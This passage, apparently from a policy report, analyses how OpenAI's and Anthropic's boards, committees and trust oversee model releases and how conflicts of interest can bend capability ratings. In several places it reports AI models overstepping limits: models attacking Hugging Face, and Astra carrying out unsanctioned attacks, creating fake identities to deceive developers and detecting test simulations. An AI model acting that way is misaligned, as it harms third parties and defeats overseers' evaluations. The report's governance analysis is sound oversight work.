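Before 2024, OpenAI's board had more formal power than either of these bodies. It controlled the for-profit company outright and could declare that a system was AGI. But former directors have said it often learned of important events late or by accident.

Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, told *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

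OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve releases of their most capable models. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without that board's approval, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Nobody told OpenAI's directors, who found out when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting.

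The directors removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, cited that review in reply to Toner and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

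In his reply, he addressed why the board fired Altman. He did not dispute that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, or explain how they could have overseen a safety process without knowing that someone had skipped it. The board had the power to act, but it acted so late, and with so little public explanation, that it could not uphold its decision.

### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI first planned a restructuring that would leave its nonprofit with charitable work and no special control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, pressed for a stronger role for the nonprofit. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) examines in detail. Not For Private Gain is a campaign whose authors include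 a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers.

Under these terms, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It oversees the safety and security of model development and release across the company. It can require new safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

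If OpenAI's chief executive rates a new model High in cybersecurity and finds its safeguards adequate, the Preparedness Framework would allow the release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could still hold the model back for another month of testing, without having to show that the rating was wrong or that anyone had broken a rule.

Under the second major concession, the directors of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, must consider only the mission on safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests. In the example, they could not count the month's lost sales as a reason to release the model. This rule is stricter than the one for Anthropic's directors, who must also weigh shareholders' interests. But OpenAI's directors still decide which questions count as safety questions. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not clearly cover other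 areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the terms. They can also intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duty to the mission, which could in principle include letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. Senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least once a quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year.

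Those meetings are too infrequent to catch most disputed releases in time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting that it was Critical. The company must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of a transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights over OpenAI Group, but Not For Private Gain describes no similar notice for the release of a model.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

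The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. In November 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors appeared to sit on both boards. The Foundation's power to appoint and replace directors would be a strong check if different people sat on the two boards.

According to OpenAI, the Foundation's board consists of Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Christiano, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC, is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI Group. The attorneys general also required the nonprofit to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who serves only on its board. Christiano, a researcher known for his work on training AI from human feedback, fills that role. He joined in September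 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Both men attend the Group board's meetings as non-voting observers.

If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, six votes are enough, so Kolter and Christiano would need at least four colleagues to vote with them, all of whom also sit on the board they would be correcting. Directors who sit on both boards have to keep track of which duty they owe at any moment, and the attorneys general require them to attend yearly training on it. Not For Private Gain doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could keep track consistently. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thought the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

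Altman sits on both boards that might question a release he has approved. He is the only Foundation director whom OpenAI does not describe as independent, and he cannot sit on OpenAI Group's audit and risk, pay, or nominating committees. He was a member of the SSC when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September, leaving Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as its members. Christiano has since joined the committee, though OpenAI's page on its structure does not list the current members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on it, most of its members also sit on the for-profit board.

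Shareholders can also remove a Group director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation objects, a removal needs the support of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. Microsoft could therefore block it by voting against it or by not voting. Removing a cautious director over the Foundation's objection looks difficult for now, but it would get easier if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

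### A power to intervene, with no duty to approve

Accounts differ on how much the SSC decides. The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Not For Private Gain refers to the nonprofit's "approval rights" over safety decisions. But the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or a designee, and OpenAI mentioned no role for the committee in Astra's release.

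These accounts are compatible if "final say" means that the SSC can overrule a release but OpenAI does not have to wait for its approval. OpenAI could then release a model if the committee was too busy, divided or uninformed to intervene in time, whereas if approval were required, the model would be held back until the committee agreed.

The strongest measure the public terms mention is halting a release, so it is unclear whether the SSC could also stop a training run or a model's use inside the company. This gap is significant because the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during OpenAI's own research. The terms also don't mention ratings, though the SSC could presumably demand the safeguards that go with a Critical rating without changing the rating itself. The terms require the SSC's powers to match its practice before the restructuring, but a September 2024 document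 that apparently describes those powers is not public.

Kolter can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives all the information the Group's directors receive. This protects him from being excluded, but executives could still withhold information from the whole board. It would not have helped with ChatGPT's launch, which the directors did not know about. The Foundation's access to OpenAI's models, research and employees may be more useful, because it lets the committee find things out without waiting for a briefing, though doing so takes time and staff. Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not oversee a company of thousands of employees alone, and called for full-time staff and outside experts to support the committee.

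Employees may also be less willing to volunteer information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They said that their dismissal, and the way OpenAI communicated it, had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They had an obvious grievance and gave only one side of the dispute, but a board that once learned of a skipped safety review from an employee's passing remark has good reason to take their complaint seriously.

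Christiano's arrival should make the committee better at judging technical claims. He joined six days after Astra's release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the problem seriously, but he advised outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

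### How Anthropic chooses its trustees

Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. Anthropic's board chose them in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the public cannot charge it for the risks it imposes. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. The trust is meant to make most of the board accountable to someone besides shareholders.

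Self-election protects the trustees from investors and executives, but nobody outside the group can normally replace a weak trustee. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

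The trust had four members in late October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive.

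The trustees are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their backgrounds may be enough for choosing directors, but are a weakness when trustees must decide whether a Risk Report of nearly 200 pages has understated a danger, because they will depend on others to tell them where to look.

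### How the trust could stop a release

The trust's main power is to elect members of Anthropic's board. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise this to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust elects four of them.

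That majority was incomplete in the weeks before Anthropic's public offering. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the trust's directors as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust had not filled its fourth seat since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If the board had split along those lines, the vote would have been tied three to three, and the company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For several months, the trust's directors could therefore have lost a vote about a release to the chief executive who had approved it, solely because of the vacancy.

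Apart from its veto in marginal-risk cases and its right to request an outside review, the trust has to work through directors.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer might judge a new model's risk to be low and approve its release, while the trustees think the evidence is too thin. The trustees could share their doubts with the board, and if the directors agreed, they could instruct the chief executive to wait. If not, the trustees could replace some of the directors and try again. Each step takes time, and the model might be public before the first was finished.

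Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have good reasons to test future models carefully. It never meant them to approve releases, and it left "the decisions of consequence" to the board. But the board's role in releases is also unclear. Frazier had seen nothing in the company's prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that a board committee on safety and risk helps oversee such matters. He still wanted investors to ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust, and who ensures that any required approval comes before a release.

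The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions that could greatly alter the company. One example in loops' post is transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An ordinary release to customers does not seem to require this notice.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its right to elect four directors, but the offering changed who elects the other three and placed a check on one of the trust's choices.

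Anthropic's common shareholders previously elected two directors, and investors with preferred shares elected one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders now jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of those three directors. Outside investors can therefore no longer force a director onto the board as long as the founders agree. If the founders cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

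The check applies to one "designated" director among the trust's four. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of another TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and put the decision to an employee vote. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct.

The trust can freely fill three of the seven board seats and the founders can fill three, so the designated director holds the deciding vote whenever the two sides disagree. In such a dispute, the trust might have to win over Anthropic's employees before it could put its preferred person in that seat. Employees could be a good safeguard, since many of them joined the company because of its mission. But they also tend to own its shares, and OpenAI's employees helped defeat their own board in 2023.

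The offering made the arrangement less secret. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had acknowledged that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which it called a failsafe for an experimental design.

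Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement, so outsiders can examine the rules. Mowshowitz reads them as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That reading shifts the concern from outside investors to insiders, including Dario Amodei, a founder and one of the two officers whose rulings the trust is supposed to check.

Few shareholders could go to court to enforce the agreement on the trust's behalf. An investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake until the case ends. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May, a tenth of the whole company would have cost almost $97 billion. The voting trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement in their own right. If the trustees did not defend their powers, the public would mostly depend on the company and the founders to do so,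 even though those powers are meant to restrain them.

### No known intervention

As far as the public record shows, the clearest delays and restrictions of 2026 all came from executives. OpenAI's management slowed work on Astra in August, and Anthropic's management kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Amodei announced the November pause in releasing new advanced models. In their published explanations, the companies don't attribute any of these decisions to the SSC or the LTBT.

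This could mean that oversight works out of public view. Executives who expect a committee to object may add safeguards first, and trustees may give their most useful advice in private. It could equally mean that nobody on these bodies has ever pressed an objection against the executives' wishes. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's safety incidents by mid-September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

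Written records would help tell these possibilities apart. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to document the committee's decisions on important releases as they are made, with evidence that the committee considered only the mission. Sharma proposed naming anyone who overrides a pause and recording their reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later".

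## Conflicts of interest and how they can bend a rating

The executives these boards and trusts oversee have their own reasons to prefer one ruling over another. Some own large stakes in the company, and some lead the research that produced the model. Their company also writes the thresholds it applies, and its rivals may be about to release something similar. These conflicts affect different steps of a ruling, so a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

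### Deciders who own shares

Share ownership matters most when executives make the final decision about a finding that would delay a release. Anthropic's share filing shows how much stock its decision-makers own. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued the holdings at $58.90 a share, the price in the company's last private funding round.

| Person | Part in rulings | Other post | Shares | Value |
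|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Rules as chief executive | Director | 240.6 million | $14.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024 | Chief science officer | 242.4 million | $14.3 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | First RSO | Chief architect | 231.8 million | $13.7 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | Chairs the board that receives the rulings | President | 241.4 million | $14.2 billion |

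Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.4% of the company. If news of a delay lowered the share price by 5%, Dario Amodei's stake would lose about $710 million. All seven planned to sell some shares in the public offering, so the share price that autumn mattered to them directly. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens the motive for personal gain, but they may still want more to give.

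Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and those reviewers' superiors, from having a financial interest in the company or a close relative there. Anthropic has no such rule for its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the brother of the company's president, Daniela Amodei, a relationship that would disqualify an outside reviewer.

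Less is known about OpenAI. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in 2026, but Altman then put the plan on hold (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), so OpenAI has no public list of shareholders and their stakes. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's extensive personal investments. If a company he partly owns sells to OpenAI, he could gain from OpenAI's growth without owning any OpenAI shares. The Preparedness Framework has no rule about the financial interests of the chief executive or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

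### Deciders who lead the research

Someone who rules on a model's capability level and also runs the research can influence the ruling early, while staff are choosing tests and interpreting unclear results. A chief science officer has helped decide what a model should be good at, and will have a view of its abilities before reading any report on them. Pride in the work may lead the officer to overrate the model, or months of watching it fail may lead them to underrate it. Neither mistake requires dishonesty, so disclosing financial interests would not reveal it.

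Budgets and appointments can also influence a rating. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for "resourcing" the framework, so the person who decides on releases also sets the budget for testing. Members of the SAG serve one-year terms, so a member who recommends a long delay may need the chief executive's approval to stay on later that year.

Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and publishes its safety goals partly to make them harder to neglect.

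Giving the decision to someone outside research would remove this conflict, but few people understand a new model well without having worked on it. A decider who doesn't understand the model will depend on those who do.

### A company that can rewrite its threshold

A company can influence a ruling by choosing what counts as crossing the threshold, both before testing begins and after results come in. At both companies, the executives who rule on models also help change the policy, though Anthropic's executives need board approval to do so. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

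Some revisions to developers' safety policies have removed duties. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed this threshold to a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need ASL-3 protection. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework, although it had rated its o1 model "medium" in that area. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

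Other changes have added checks, such as the trust's right to request an outside review. A company should also be free to correct a bad threshold, since applying it would produce bad rulings. The timing of a change is often more informative than its direction. Anthropic's narrower definition of insider threats, for example, raises questions mainly because it came just before the company had to meet the standard. A company that must change a threshold while a model is close to it could apply both wordings to that model and publish both results, so that readers can see whether the new wording changed the outcome.

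### Rivals and the cost of delay

Competition influences the release decision, and through it the rating, because the people deciding know what the company will lose if the rating is high. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of such losses. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but scrapped it after poor results on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He thought companies that trail the leaders, such as Google and Meta, had "huge incentives" to push past safety concerns.

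Long-term spending adds to the pressure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $800 million a week, whether or not the newest model was on sale. This figure is not the cost of a delay, because the company could use the same computers for older models or research. Mowshowitz also counted $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, which suggests it could survive a long delay.

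His more worrying conclusion from the filing was that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic therefore has to judge whether its own systems have crossed a threshold for automated research that is close to its commercial goal.

Both companies have rules for responding to rivals' safeguards. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

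### A simple model of the ruling

A rough formula shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a developer declares a threshold crossed when

p × h × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and L is the expected harm to society if the model has crossed it but the company acts as if it had not. The company bears only a share of that harm, h, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. C is what the company loses by delaying the model.

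In an invented case, L is $50 billion, h is 5% and C is $500 million. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company's expected loss is $2.5 billion (5% of $50 billion), so it declares only when p is above 20% (0.5 ÷ 2.5). Society bears the full $50 billion, so at the same $500 million cost its break-even point is 1% (0.5 ÷ 50). Delay may also cost customers and patients money, but even if the cost to society were $2 billion, its break-even point would rise only to 4%.

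If the evidence puts p at 10%, the company's expected loss of $250 million is less than the $500 million cost of a delay, so it does not declare. Society faces an expected harm of $5 billion, so it disagrees with the company's decision even though both read the evidence correctly.

The table starts from stronger evidence, with p at 25%, which would lead the company to declare. Any one of the four conflicts can reverse that ruling.

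| Case | What changes | p × h × L | C | Declares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added conflict | Nothing | $625 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Decider will sell 40% of their shares before any harm occurs | h falls from 5% to 3% | $375 million | $500 million | No |
| Decider led the research and trusts the model | Estimated p falls to 15% | $375 million | $500 million | No |
| Company narrows the threshold | p falls to 10% under the new wording | $250 million | $500 million | No |
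| Rival is about to release a similar model | C rises | $625 million | $800 million | No |

Less obviously, owning shares also leads a person to reason as the company would. Someone who owns 1.4% of the company and keeps those shares bears 1.4% of the company's loss on either side, so the break-even point stays at 20%. A decision-maker with no stake might give more weight to the public's 1%.

The gap between what a company can lose and what society can lose grows with the size of the possible harm, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the share of the harm that its shareholders bear (h) cannot exceed 10%. Capability thresholds exist mainly to address harms of this kind.

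Preparing the stronger safeguards in advance narrows the gap. If they are ready, as Anthropic's were for Claude Opus 4, and declaring costs only $50 million, the company's break-even point falls from 20% to 2%.

Executives don't use this formula to decide ratings, and many of them care about harm their company would never have to pay for. The formula helps show the direction of each pressure, but not its strength at a particular company.

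### When a high rating helps the company

A dangerous model is also impressive, so a high rating may attract publicity or investor interest. If this benefit is worth B, the company declares when p × h × L + B > C. With B at $200 million in the same example, the break-even point falls from 20% to 12%. If B exceeds C, the company gains by declaring regardless of the evidence.

At Astra's launch, TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the Critical rating together with OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model. When OpenAI confirmed the rating, the safeguards were ready and the release was two days away, so it gave up little by doing so. Its announcement on 7 August that Astra might be Critical is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it came with immediate restrictions on its own research.

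Jackson expected people to dismiss the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as publicity too. He accepted that executives' hyperbole has made their products seem more powerful, but said that many people in the field sincerely believe in the dangers and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of them. Cancelling a product is also expensive, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

The direction of the bias probably depends on the claim's consequences. A company has reason to understate a capability when admitting it would require a halt or costly safeguards, and to overstate one when the claim creates no obligations, as with OpenAI's talk of an AGI era. Under its old contract with Microsoft, OpenAI even stood to gain financially from declaring AGI early.

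### Auditors paid by the polluter

Nobody has run an experiment on AI companies' ratings, but there is a good one on a similar conflict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant ordinarily chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half to a different system.

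Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants it covered then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the difference.

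An AI developer that rates its own model is less independent than even the ordinary Gujarat auditors, who at least worked for separate firms. The trial tested its changes together, so it does not show which mattered most, but a developer could still copy some of them. For example, it could let someone else choose and pay the evaluators, and have a second team repeat a random sample of tests.

The repeat tests would be harder to interpret for AI. Particulates are measured in a set unit with a standard instrument, whereas two honest teams may disagree about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. The Gujarat researchers could also see hundreds of readings pile up below the limit, but AI developers make too few rulings for a pattern to show. A single near miss, such as Anthropic's private estimate that AI was speeding up its research by just under a factor of two, is no evidence of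 bias.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's case is closer to AI in that the people who judged the product worked for its maker. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, the delegated work came to include MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

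The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in its *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX, described strong commercial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX, which gave it a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey of these authorised employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

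The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than it would have lost on simulator training. Since the company bore such a large loss, a small h does not explain its decision. A better explanation is that it underestimated p, because commercial goals affected which facts people passed on and how seriously they took them. Even if an AI company's leaders sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe, making the company pay for one might not be enough if bad news doesn't reach them.

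The comparison has limits. Boeing's employees exercised authority that belonged to the FAA, which could have taken it back, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting for any agency when they decide that a model is below their own thresholds. Aviation also had detailed technical standards and decades of accidents to learn from, though delegation still failed there.

### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

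*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the framework leaves the chief executive free to give in to all these pressures. The paper applies affordance analysis, a method for studying what an object lets people do, to the text of the policy. It classifies each passage by whether it demands an action, requests or encourages it, or only allows it. A demand, in this sense, is something nobody can work around.

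They found no demands in OpenAI's framework. It requests tests in three areas, which they match to a small minority of the 24 categories in a database of AI risks. It also allows the chief executive to overrule or bypass the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A board committee provides oversight, but they classify this as a request too. They also argue that OpenAI encourages releasing models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because it dropped that level from the framework and requires no extra safeguards below High.

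The argument about the chief executive is convincing because it follows from OpenAI's own description of who decides. The argument about "medium" models is weaker. Declining to require special safeguards for a model is not the same as encouraging its release, and any policy with a threshold must leave some models below it. Another argument for the claim that the framework demands nothing is that it is only a PDF file, but that is true of every voluntary policy, so it does not help distinguish a strict one from a loose one.

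The paper also wrongly describes Altman, the chief executive, as co-leading the Safety and Security Committee, which he had left a year earlier. After the paper appeared, the attorneys general secured the committee's power to halt a release, which gives outsiders more assurance than the framework alone did.

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in 2026, but that does not refute the paper, which is about what the company has bound itself to do. Under the same text, a different chief executive could have interpreted the halt rule more loosely.

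### The case for letting insiders rule

A serious argument for self-certification is that a developer's own staff know the system best. They can test versions without safety training, use far more computing power than an outside evaluator, and watch a model for months. Irregular, for example, tested Astra under tighter limits than OpenAI's own specialists did, and an outside judge who had only Irregular's results might have given the model a lower rating.

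But insiders also miss things. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems. Later that month, as Jackson reports, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Insiders' knowledge of the system is a good reason to have them gather evidence, but a weaker reason to leave the final judgement to them alone.

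Companies have also acted against their immediate interests, which is hard to explain if executives care only about the next quarter's revenue. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and Altman gave safety as his reason for postponing the public offering.

Capability ratings that hold back a model's release are easier to explain if the company is protecting itself. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another incident would have harmed the company far more than before, so even a purely self-interested developer would have become more cautious. Outsiders also don't see the ratings that a company talks itself out of making. They usually just see a model released on schedule.

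The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the defence only in part. OpenAI stopped the release because the model was more deceptive and more likely to overstep its instructions, not because of a capability rating. The case therefore shows that the company is willing to accept losses, but it provides little evidence about whether its ratings are accurate. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but still thought it "negligent and naive" to leave such choices to any private company. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and will again judge for itself whether it has fixed the problem.

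## Checks by staff, outside reviewers and the law

Employees, outside reviewers and governments can examine a developer's capability ratings to some extent, but none of them can replace a rating with their own. Governments can, however, penalise a company for breaking its own rules or restrict a model directly.

| Who checks | Evidence they can see | Can they publish a disagreement? | What they can do about the model |
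|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's employees | The full Risk Report, for at least 200 of them | Yes, though confidentiality may limit the details | Nothing directly |
| Outside reviewers such as METR | Whatever the company shares, sometimes including unredacted reports | Usually, after the company has read the text | Nothing directly |
| US agencies, under an order of June 2026 | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer offers it | Unclear; OpenAI itself announced the outcome for Astra | Nothing under that order, though other laws can restrict access |
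| California's attorney general | Documents, by subpoena | Yes, by going to court | Seek penalties for breaking the law |
| European Commission | The model and its source code, once it is on the market | Yes, in a formal decision | Order the company to restrict or withdraw it |

### Employees who disagree

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, employees can anonymously report that the company has broken its rules, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate, record its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

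This procedure works best for definite breaches, such as a missed deadline or a safeguard that nobody switched on. A disputed rating is harder to report because the policy leaves its interpretation to the RSO. If an employee believes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, the two officers do not break the policy by reading the evidence differently.

Anthropic's policy requires that at least one board member receive any complaint about the RSO. It has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive, who rules on every Risk Report together with the RSO.

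Staff can also speak publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Goryachev notes that California's AI safety law, SB 53, also legally protects employees who raise such concerns. The law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on them. An engineer who tells a journalist that they think a rating is too low therefore could not rely on this protection.

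### Checking the procedure or the ruling

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

The ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a procedural review can miss. The reviewer would check whether staff had written a case, whether colleagues had criticised it and whether the right officers had ruled, and the company could pass on every point. METR examined whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and found that it did not. A procedural review is still useful because it can establish whether the officers saw the criticism before they ruled, and it requires less technical knowledge and access to fewer company secrets.

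In its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet its legal duties, OpenAI promises to assess at least every 12 months whether the framework is adequate. Its legal staff oversee any changes, and the company "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI could complete this assessment without re-examining any capability ratings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published the most detailed outside reviews of a developer's risk reports. In the first three reviews, it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but its objections to the supporting evidence grew.

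The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and agreed.

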